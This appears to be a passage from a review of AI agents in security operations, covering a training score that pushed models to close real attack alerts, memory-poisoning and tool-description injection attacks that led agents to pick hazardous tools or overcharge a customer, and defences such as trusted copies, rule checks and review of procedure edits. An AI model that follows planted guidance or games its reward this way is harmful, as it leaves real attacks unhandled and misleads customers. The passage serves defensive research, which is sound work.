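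Canale's training score favoured closing alerts. The model gained one point for closing a false alarm and lost one for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned half a point if the attack was real and nothing if it wasn't. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it has the higher expected score when

(1 − p) − p > 0.5 · p, which means p < 0.4.

A model that maximised this score would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being a real attack. After this stage, the models from six training runs closed 43% to 86% of alerts about attack types they hadn't seen in training, compared with 36% before it. Canale considers the scoring a plausible explanation but couldn't confirm it.

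### Altered response procedures

No published experiment appears to have altered an organisation's own response procedures and measured what an agent then did. Park and colleagues planted exploit write-ups rather than response procedures. It is therefore unknown how often an agent would follow the workstation procedure with the early restart, although some related experiments make it plausible that many agents would.

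The closest study is *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which planted false guidance in an agent's long-term memory. The agent had to choose between a safe tool, such as one that diagnoses a faulty process, and a legitimate but hazardous one, such as one that shuts down the server. For each scenario, the researchers added three records to the 300 ordinary ones in memory: a supposed fact, a report of a past incident and a policy recommendation. None ordered the agent to use a particular tool.

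Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the agents chose the hazardous tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of cases. In one comparison, the attack succeeded more often with one record of each type (78.6%) than with three of the same type (59.4%). An intruder who edited a company's procedure might likewise succeed more often by also planting an incident report that seemed to justify the change. Using a separate model to detect suspicious memories lowered the attack's success rate only to 54.9%.

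MemMorph was tested on general tool-use tasks with a single decision, not on SOC investigations. The main results also compare it with other attacks rather than with a clean memory, so they don't show how often the agents would have picked the hazardous tool without an attack.

*RATION* (2026) describes an agent that followed an invented rule in material it had reason to trust. The attacker added a billing rule to the description of one of the agent's tools, instructing the agent to round amounts up to the next ten dollars. The agent retrieved the correct bill of $75.89 but told the customer it was $80. Restoring tool descriptions from a trusted copy before each use cut the success rates of two attack methods from 12.0% and 15.7% to 1.2%. The same measure could protect response procedures if the intruder can't edit the trusted copy and the copy was correct to begin with.

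An agent may also fail to follow a genuine procedure. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026), two models proposed responses to 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC. Adding the same policy text to the prompt slightly reduced rule violations by GPT-5.2 but sharply increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an increase comparable in size to a rise from 40% to 90%. An altered procedure could therefore affect models just as differently, and an experiment would need the original procedure as a control.

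SOCpilot also checks each proposed plan against rules that software applies without a model. In the main test, this check removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval. Another rule requires evidence collection before recovery, and the software inserts that step if a plan omits it. A similar rule could reinsert the memory-copy step before the restart, regardless of the edited page's instructions. None of the 200 incidents triggered the ordering rule, so its value in real cases is untested. The rules would also need to be stored separately from the procedures, or an intruder could change both.

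*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an agent that suggests edits to the procedures it uses. It recommends keeping a revision history of those procedures and reviewing every change, as with program code. A reviewer who knows why the memory copy comes first could reject a bad edit, whether it came from an intruder, an administrator's pasting error or a misled agent.
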